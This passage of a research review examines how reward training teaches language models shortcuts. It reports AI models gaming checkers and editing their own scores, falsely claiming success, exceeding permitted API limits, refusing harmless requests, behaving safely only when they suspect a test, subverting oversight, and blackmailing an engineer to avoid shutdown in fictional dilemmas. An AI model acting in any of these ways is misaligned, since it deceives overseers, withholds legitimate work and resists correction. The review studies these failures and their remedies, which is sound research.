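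The proof assumes a model that uses only the shortcut. A model that had learned the causal feature could solve all 1,000 kinds, so the bound would not apply to it. The theorem therefore shows how much collapse would hurt performance, but gives no further reason to expect collapse.

The definition of coverage also fits poorly with the advice Chen and colleagues draw from it, which is to add counterfactual data (training cases that separate the shortcut from sound reasoning). A class counts toward η only if the training data contain an example whose shortcut holds for that class. If researchers add problems from the other 200 kinds, with correct answers that contradict the shortcut, these examples do not make the shortcut hold for any new class, so η stays at 0.8 and the bound at 0.1.

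The advice is still sensible, but the reason comes from Theorem 1. Once the training data include cases where the shortcut fails, S no longer accounts for all the reward, and a model can earn more by learning C. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* similarly argues that more data alone cannot separate a correlation from a cause, and that a model needs evidence from interventions. A better definition might count the classes in which training separates the shortcut from sound reasoning, but the bound would then need a new proof. Chen and colleagues leave measuring coverage to future work, so their experiment does not test the bound.

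### Theorem 3: process rewards as a filter

The third theorem is meant to explain why process rewards help. It treats reasoning as a chain of steps, each following from the one before. A shortcut jumps from the question to the answer, so a model that relies on it must invent the steps in between. A checker that scores each step will reject these invented steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that no model can follow the shortcut and also maximize the process reward. They call process rewards a "topological filter" because these rewards exclude a region of possible solutions.

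The theorem applies only if the shortcut cannot produce valid steps, and that condition is most of its conclusion. A model that has memorized final answers may have no derivation to give, but other shortcuts produce valid steps. For example, a model that always uses the standard order of operations evaluates 2 + 3 × 4 by writing 3 × 4 = 12 and then 2 + 12 = 14. Both steps are valid unless the question specifies that addition comes before multiplication, which makes the answer 20.

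Chen and colleagues use this shortcut in their experiment, but it does not fit the theory well. If the models trained only on ordinary problems, a process reward would have had no more basis than an outcome reward for penalizing the shortcut. If they also trained on altered rules, an outcome reward would have penalized it too, because 14 would be the wrong answer, and the screening assumption in Theorem 1 would fail.

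The theorem allows for imperfect checkers, provided their shortcuts differ from the model's. This is a reason to combine dissimilar checkers, but the experiment does not test it.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, question whether outcome rewards are inherently worse than process rewards. They prove that a learner who sees only the total reward for each attempt can estimate the reward for every step. The bound on the estimation error falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so quadrupling the attempts halves it. Learning from outcome rewards therefore needs more data than learning from process rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process rewards comes from limitations of the algorithms.

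Their proof requires data that cover the steps a good policy would take, and assumes the total reward is the sum of the rewards for individual steps. If each step's reward is meant to measure that step's validity, a check of the final answer breaks this assumption, because two errors that cancel out still earn full reward. The proof also compares policies within a single environment, so it does not cover rules that change after training. It shows that feedback on each step is not always necessary, but does not address the failure that concerns Chen and colleagues. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) is closer to their view. It found that in models that reason through internal vectors instead of words, outcome supervision degenerated into shortcuts and process supervision did not.

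### Mathematics under altered rules

Chen and colleagues took 500 problems from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each one under a changed rule, such as addition before multiplication. Removing unsolvable items left 472 problems, each in an ordinary and an altered version. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each under outcome supervision and under process supervision. An answer to an altered problem counted as correct only if it followed the new rule. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent, and the robustness gap in percentage points.

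| Model | Supervision | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.01 | 38.14 | 29.87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.92 | 58.69 | 11.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.24 | 43.64 | 35.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.06 | 73.35 | 7.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.44 | 22.03 | 24.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.80 | 36.78 | 11.02 |

Accuracy was higher with process supervision than with outcome supervision, by less than 2 points on ordinary problems and by 15 to 30 points on altered ones. A benchmark with only ordinary problems would have missed nearly all of this difference. Models trained with outcome supervision often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated with the standard order of operations.

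The cause of the difference is unclear because the paper does not identify the training problems, the reward models or the learning algorithm. Its appendix calls the study "evaluation-focused" and reports default settings for inference and evaluation. If process supervision involved altered rules and outcome supervision did not, the difference would partly reflect familiarity with such rules.

The table also lacks results for the models before either kind of supervision. Since the shortcut came from pretraining, the models may already have had a large gap at that point. The 35.60-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B therefore doesn't show whether outcome rewards strengthened the shortcut, left it unchanged or weakened it, and it would be reward-induced only if they strengthened it.

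Pretraining also undermines the link between the experiment and the theory. Chen and colleagues put the optimization complexity of reciting the standard rules at about zero. That is reasonable for a model that already knows the rules, but their definition of optimization complexity starts from random parameters. For a model with random parameters, multiplying first is not obviously easier to learn than adding first.

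Earlier research suggests that pretraining can produce such gaps. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks with altered conditions, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. Accuracy fell substantially, though it usually stayed above chance. The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common. This suggests that the models relied partly on what they had seen often in pretraining. Wu and colleagues warn that an altered task may simply be harder, and they used easy questions to check that a model had understood each new condition. Chen and colleagues report no similar check.

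Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, come closer to making the missing comparison. They altered competition problems and well-known puzzles, then compared reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, so their number would never grow. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and worked out the familiar Fibonacci sequence.

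On 50 altered MATH problems, the reasoning model R1 scored lower than its counterpart DeepSeek V3 (38.0% versus 47.0%), while the reasoning model o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4o (38.0% versus 35.5%). Both differences are within the margins of error. Qwen3-32B had a larger drop, from 47.1% to 30.6%, but that comparison was between two modes of one model, not a model before and after training.

In most of the pairs, the reasoning model was more rigid, so training for reasoning may strengthen the habit. Jang and colleagues did not determine which part of the training was responsible. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found no clear difference in either direction between reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4.5, on subtly modified elementary problems.

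### Looking inside the models

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the outcome-trained models had lost the information they needed or still had it but failed to use it. They examined Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a feature from the activity in one layer of a model. Their test problems separated symbols from their usual operations, for example by using "+" to mean multiplication.

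In the outcome-trained models, the probes identified the symbol almost perfectly from the first layer on, but their accuracy on the operation was close to chance in every layer. In the process-trained models, the probes' accuracy on the operation rose sharply between layers 16 and 24.

The difference between the two kinds of training does not show that the outcome-trained models had lost the information. The symbol appears in the input, so a probe of the first layer of almost any model would detect it. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complex form. The outcome-trained versions of these two models still solved 43.64% and 22.03% of the altered problems, which presumably required them to represent the new rules. Chen and colleagues ran the probes once per model and reported no results from before training.

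### Rewards compared with imitation

Other studies have compared outcome rewards with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They test whether outcome rewards make models brittle, but they do not show whether process rewards would do even better.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used relative directions such as "left". The researchers also tested the model with cards of a different color and on routes in new cities. SFT and RL started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation.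 The table gives scores under the changed conditions, in percent.

| Change in the test | Starting model | After outcome rewards | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, route described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, route shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
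| Card color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The card game tests Theorem 1's prediction fairly directly. Each prompt stated the value of the face cards, but the value never changed in training, so a model could ignore the statement and still earn full reward. Yet outcome rewards slightly improved performance under the new values. A plausible explanation is that reward training reinforces whatever already works. A model earned the same reward whether it read the rule or assumed a value of 10, so the reward did not favor the assumption.

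The improvement was small, and even the better-trained model solved only 15% of games under the new values. Letting the model revise its answers after written feedback from the verifier also contributed to the gain. In a separate comparison, the improvement under the new values was 0.48 points with one round of verification and 5.99 points with ten.

The effect of outcome rewards also depended on the SFT that preceded them. Without initial SFT, the model's answers were too disorganized for reward training to work. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old card values, a shortcut it had learned through imitation, and reward training could not restore its performance under the new ones.

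Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced SFT's failure to generalize and traced it to prompts that never varied. They trained a Qwen model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It succeeded 98% of the time with those commands but never with renamed ones. They then built a fake test in which the prompt specified new commands but the scoring accepted only the old ones. The model scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions.

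Using random command names in training fixed most of the problem, because the model could no longer succeed without reading the prompt. Success with unseen names rose to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples raised it to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for a Qwen model trained with outcome rewards. In the card game with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, training with random names and worked reasoning gave 89% success, and training with outcome rewards gave 80%.

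The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with outcome rewards, and its average score on twelve other reasoning benchmarks rose from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse on those benchmarks, but reward training had used eight attempts per problem, including wrong ones. When SFT used the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in total, it generalized about as well. Larger sets of solutions included more rare methods, which appeared to account for part of the gain. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL in models that process both images and text.

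These studies show that imitation need not make a model brittle, but the best imitation data came largely from reward training. Lin and colleagues first trained a model with rewards on each task, then collected its worked reasoning, keeping only correct answers. Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalized better than reward training when 90% of the SFT examples came from the reward-trained model and 10% from a larger one.

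## Shortcuts in reward models and automatic checkers

In most of the experiments so far, the reward was accurate and the shortcut was in the questions or the setting. But the reward can also depend on a shortcut feature. If a reward model gives extra points for length, training teaches the policy to write long answers, and if a test suite accepts broken programs, the policy learns to write programs that merely pass the tests.

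### How a reward model learns to favor length

Developers usually fit reward models with the preference formula given earlier, known as the *Bradley-Terry model*. With σ written out, it is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected answers helps with this, whether or not it was the reason for the choice. If the chosen answers are usually longer, the reward model can fit the data by adding points for length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length, agreeable tone and *sycophancy* (undue agreement with the user) as shortcuts of this kind.

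Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding one point per 100 words to its points for quality. Answer A is correct, has 100 words and deserves 2 points for quality. Answer B contains an error, has 300 words and deserves 1 point for quality. A scores 3 and B scores 4, so the model gives a 73% probability that people would prefer B. If the score were based on quality alone, that probability would be 27%.

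Training a policy on these scores amplifies the error. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model π₀, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy writes B 23% of the time. With β = 0.25, the figure is 86%, and with β = 0.1 it is over 99.9%.

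Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, but it leaves every ranking unchanged. A test that checks only which of two answers scores higher will therefore miss the change, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They also measured length bias in five reward models and found that the correlation between score and length averaged 0.316 in absolute value on a set of general instructions.

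### Attempts at correction

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies a counterfactual test while the reward model trains. Simple rules remove formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases from the preferred answer in each pair but keep its main content. If this changes the answer's lead over the rejected one from 1.2 points to 0.8, the change of 0.4 lowers the pair's weight in training from 1 to 0.6. A pair whose ranking flips loses more weight, but no weight falls below 0.1.

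They tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard items have surface features that poorly predict which answer is better. A standard 4-billion-parameter reward model ranked only 41.3% of the hard pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The correction raised this to 50.0%, the level of guessing, and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on easy items stayed between 90% and 92% throughout, so testing on easy items alone would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

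When the researchers calculated the correction's weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard items fell to 38.5%. A reward model's shortcuts develop as it trains, so weights based on early measurements can penalize the wrong examples. The researchers tested the reward models' rankings but not policies trained on their scores.

Ye and colleagues address several shortcuts together by penalizing a reward model when its scores correlate with any feature on a list, such as length or tone. They report better accuracy on preference data that differed from the training data, and less reliance on shortcuts in policies trained with the corrected reward. Developers must still decide which shortcuts to put on the list.

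### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting one bias can make a policy exploit a related bias, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

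As intended, the average response shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest one. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model must supply the answer itself. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

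Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident. This fits the rise in confidence but may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, since shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning.

Sycophancy is also linked to shorter responses. The researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

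Developers often check a correction on an *audit set*, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. This check can miss substitution because training changes which answers the policy gives. For example, a corrected reward model may still slightly favor confident answers. If two models are trained with it, the one whose answers initially vary widely in confidence can shift much further toward confident answers than the one whose answers hardly vary, because training has more to select from. The reward model's scores on the audit set are the same in both cases.

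Lamparth and colleagues proved more generally that no score calculated on the audit set can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The auditor can distinguish them by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction on both true quality and the other biases, but only for biases that someone has thought to measure.

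They also retested a published correction for length bias. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models, the strongest ones, now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. In three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

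### Human approval of wrong answers

Reward models imitate human judges, so a policy that exploits a reward model's weaknesses may also learn to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

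For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot website. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct. The table shows how RLHF affected the evaluators, with rates in percent.

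| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

After RLHF, the reading model gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model produced less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but was partly wrong.

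Wen and colleagues presented this as a natural result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the policy saw only about the first 482, and the reward models did not see the passage. So in most cases, the policy could not have worked out the answer, and the reward models could not have checked it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

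They then reran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model that could read them, and prompts that asked for written reasoning. This time, accuracy rose substantially with the reward. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the poor accuracy, but the change of model or prompt also mattered.

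The original researchers replied that many companies truncate text in training, and that human judges often lack the time to check long documents. Their result is still useful evidence about training where nobody checks the facts, because a reward can then depend only on how convincing an answer sounds, but it is weak evidence about RLHF with full information. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where truncation was less severe and affected about 30% of the problem descriptions.

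### Answer keys, software tests and model judges

Automatic checkers avoid the need to model human preferences, but they can still reward a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors and conclude that the errors' effect on training depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger them than on how common they are.

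Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example when "1/2" does not match "0.5". On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because they check only some of what a program should do. One study searched for faulty repairs that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and found such a repair for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled.

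If a checker errs at random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

With rates of 10% and 20%, J is 0.7, so training still favors right answers but usually learns more slowly. Some models tolerate far more noise. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on mathematics problems even when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions. With accurate rewards, it reached 75.85%.

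Checker errors do much more damage when the policy can reliably trigger them. In one controlled arithmetic task, a model trained with an accurate checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also rewarded wrong responses that contained the word "python", accuracy was 0.6%. The model learned to use the word as a shortcut because GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts. It did not learn the shortcut when the trigger worked only half the time.

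Model judges have weaknesses like this even when no one has planted them. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B approved an average of 80.6% of responses that contained only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase, and GPT-4o approved an average of 14.6%. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:".

Some false positives do little harm. Incomplete tests for one set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but did not affect accuracy on other problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit them.

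A judge's error rate can also change as the policy changes. In one medical experiment, a language model scored answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share showed no such trend. But other judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric had left out something important.

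Repairs help, but the evidence for them is narrow. Retraining one judge on the phrases known to fool it cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

### Loopholes in the training environment

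A policy can also exploit the environment around a checker. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests this with four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes them:

- In the compliance game, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. Models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test, and unsafely otherwise.
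- In the self-grading game, models reported whether their own answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to claim success regardless.
- In the summarization game, the reward measured word overlap, and capable models raised the overlap at the expense of quality.
- In the tampering game, models submitted code in a file that also contained an editable score. They learned to change the score instead of solving the task.

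The models received no instruction to cheat. In the compliance and self-grading games, they found the exploit by chance, and the reward then reinforced it. In the summarization game, the exploit earned reward from the start. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while cheating became more common, so monitoring performance alone could miss the problem.

The two accounts differ on how far the exploits spread. IBM Research likens them to general skills that carry over to new tasks, while the paper describes the transfer as "structured but limited". The paper also reports that models could learn exploits by imitating other models. In several cases, an exploit was more persistent when learned through reward than when learned by imitation.

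### When breaking a rule earns more

The reward need not contain an error to teach bad behavior. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studies tasks in which the reward measures useful work accurately but ignores a rule about how to do it. Each task meets two conditions. An agent can complete it within the rule, and

highest reward within the rule < highest reward from breaking it.

In one task, the agent completes computing jobs by using local machines and sending requests to an outside service through an API (a programming interface). The instructions limit the number of requests, but nothing stops the agent from exceeding the limit. The reward is the value of the completed jobs, so the agent can earn more by sending extra requests, which let it complete more real work.

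Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on this task and a similar one about allocating resources. Each figure in the table comes from 48 attempts at new API tasks. A *profitable violation* breaks the limit and earns more than any strategy that stays within it could. Work is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with a penalty |
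|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Rewarding the agent only for work made it more capable. When the extra requests were allowed, it did nearly all the available work. An evaluation that measured only work would have shown improvement everywhere. But the reward didn't depend on whether the agent had permission, so the agent had no incentive to take the limit into account. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which went wrong only when conditions changed, this agent was already getting more reward for the wrong behavior during training.

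The comparison with the starting model shows that the reward caused the change. The reward strengthened a habit the model already had and also produced violations where Shen had seen none. On nine API tasks, the starting model never broke the limit in 36 attempts, while a model trained on work alone broke it and gained from doing so in 32 of 36.

In Shen's experiment, limiting such conflicts to some of the training tasks delayed the habit of profitable violations but did not prevent it. Shen trained one agent with conflicts in 25% of its tasks and another with conflicts in all of them. After the same amount of training, the rate of profitable violations on the API task was 18.8% for the first agent and 81.3% for the second. As training continued, the first agent's rate rose to 97.9% after 128 updates.

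Shen also tested a task whose reward could be manipulated. The agent had to repair software and publish evidence that it worked, but the reward depended on the published report. After training, the agent broke the rules in all 48 attempts, compared with one before training. Even with wider permission, its real repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208. Checking the work itself would have exposed the problem here.

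The remedy was to subtract 1 from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule at any point. In theory, a penalty λ makes compliance the best strategy if it exceeds the profit from cheating:

λ > (highest reward from breaking the rule) − (highest reward within it).

If the two rewards were 0.9 and 0.7, any penalty above 0.2 would be enough. With the penalty, profitable violations on the API task disappeared. The agent did not simply become cautious, since it still did more work than the starting model. In one pair of tasks, it made 9 requests under one limit and 17 under a higher one.

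The penalty was less effective once an agent had learned to break the API limit. Shen took an agent already trained on work alone and continued its training with and without the penalty. The agent broke the limit in 44 of 48 attempts without the penalty and in 34 with it.

The harm from training on work alone and the protection from the penalty both carried over to tasks outside the training. In one set of tasks, the agent had to renew its evidence and approvals when the rules changed partway through. The starting model finished 67.2% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on work alone and 89.1% for the agent trained with the penalty. All three completed all of the work. On harder tasks that also involved changing permissions, the penalty raised the share of attempts without a violation only from 45.3% to 56.3%.

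These results come from one small model, and most conditions had only one trained agent. The penalty also depended on code that recorded every action and could detect every violation. If a checker misses some violations, breaking the rules can still increase the agent's reward, and the agent can learn which violations are not penalized.

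## Safety training that holds only in familiar situations

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and accept human oversight, partly by rewarding them when they do. This training can teach a shortcut by linking good conduct to surface features of the training cases, even though it does not deliberately reward unsafe answers, as the compliance game did for one style of request.

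Suppose every harmful request in training is a chat message containing alarming words, and no harmless request contains them. A model that refuses because a request is harmful earns the same reward as one that refuses because of the words. The two models behave differently only in situations missing from training. The one that relies on the words will refuse a harmless request that contains them. It may also do something harmful in an unfamiliar situation, for example when it is managing a company's email and nobody has written anything alarming. Both models would get the same score on a safety test made of chats similar to those in training.

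### Refusals that depend on wording

Needless refusals are the easier of these two errors to measure. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests from a safety dataset, changing only what was needed to make them harmless. A request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. The researchers then took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it, with supervised fine-tuning, to refuse the harmful originals. The table shows the percentage of the harmless versions that it refused.

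| Harmless requests | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful originals | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Loosest paraphrases | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

A model trained only on refusals can fit its data by refusing everything, so the last column is more informative. In that column, refusals became less common as requests were worded less like those in training, which suggests that the wording triggered the refusals.

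Adding ordinary data did not solve the problem. After training that included about 22,000 general requests with helpful answers, the model still refused 95.75% of GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with none before training. Replacing the general requests with just 248 examples based on the harmless rewrites reduced that figure to 0.99%, but the model still refused 56% of another set of harmless requests. It also complied with more harmful requests, 7.95% on one benchmark compared with 1.36% when trained with the general requests.

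These models learned to refuse by imitation, so reward did not induce the shortcut. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar effect in other models fine-tuned on refusals, which rejected more than 20% of requests that only seemed toxic. Stock refusal phrases may contribute to this effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) hypothesizes that when many training answers begin with the same refusal statement, a model can learn to associate that statement with surface wording in the requests.

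Safety training can take a shortcut, making a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training and found that the training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens more than those of later ones. The shortcut works because even a model without safety training tends to continue safely after an opening such as "I cannot". If an unfamiliar exchange leads a safety-trained model to begin differently, the rest of its answer may not be safe.

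### From chats to agentic tasks

In an *agentic* task, a model uses tools, for instance to edit files or send email, often over many steps. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) found that safety training could work in chats but not in such tasks. The researchers trained models in programming environments with loopholes, which the models learned to exploit. Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that the models also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task leads to misconduct in unrelated settings.

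MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterward, the models behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A developer who tested them only in chats would have concluded that the safety training had worked. One of the effective remedies was making that training more varied.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread of misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but did not repeat the safety training. They trained the model with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it had to cheat to pass. It learned to cheat nearly every time and scored worse on tests of misalignment than models trained with the loopholes closed. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.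 The wider misalignment therefore depended on both the reward and how the prompt framed cheating. Anthropic's study had found the same, but Jose and Stastny cite another replication in which the prompt gave no measurable benefit.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated misconduct by Anthropic's Claude 4 models in fictional agentic dilemmas, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Claude's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this training had not taught Claude how to act in the dilemmas, so it fell back on expectations about AI from its pretraining data, including science fiction.

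One experiment, which resembles a counterfactual test, changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The name had no bearing on the right course of action, but Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. It also misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Its good conduct was partly tied to the character that safety training had taught it to play.

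If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail came from a gap in what the safety training covered, not from a reward-induced shortcut. Their later experiments support this, because further reinforcement learning on harmlessness improved even the baseline model's behavior.

The researchers also tested whether they could narrow the gap without agentic tasks. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat environments, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for those requests, yet the model improved faster on the dilemmas. The effect was small, and the researchers changed the tools and system prompts together, so the tools may not account for all of it. But one would expect it if the model had linked good conduct to the plain chat format.

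### Training on the test or teaching the reasons

The obvious remedy was to train on dilemmas like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could achieve its goal by unethical means, and kept only examples in which it declined. They then produced a second, improved set of answers by temporarily adding instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, during generation. These answers discussed ethics and values more openly. In a third dataset, a user asked for advice about a dilemma that the AI itself did not face, and the assistant gave a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

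The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 22% |
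| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with better reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered misbehavior on the test but not in separate automated audits. Training on the advice data matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did best overall on an older version of the audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

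Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on artificial dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with newer methods. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of interpretability research, also reports that Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment rose from 0% to 8% when researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with being in a test. Changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, but the result suggests that some of Sonnet 4.5's good conduct depended on recognizing the test.

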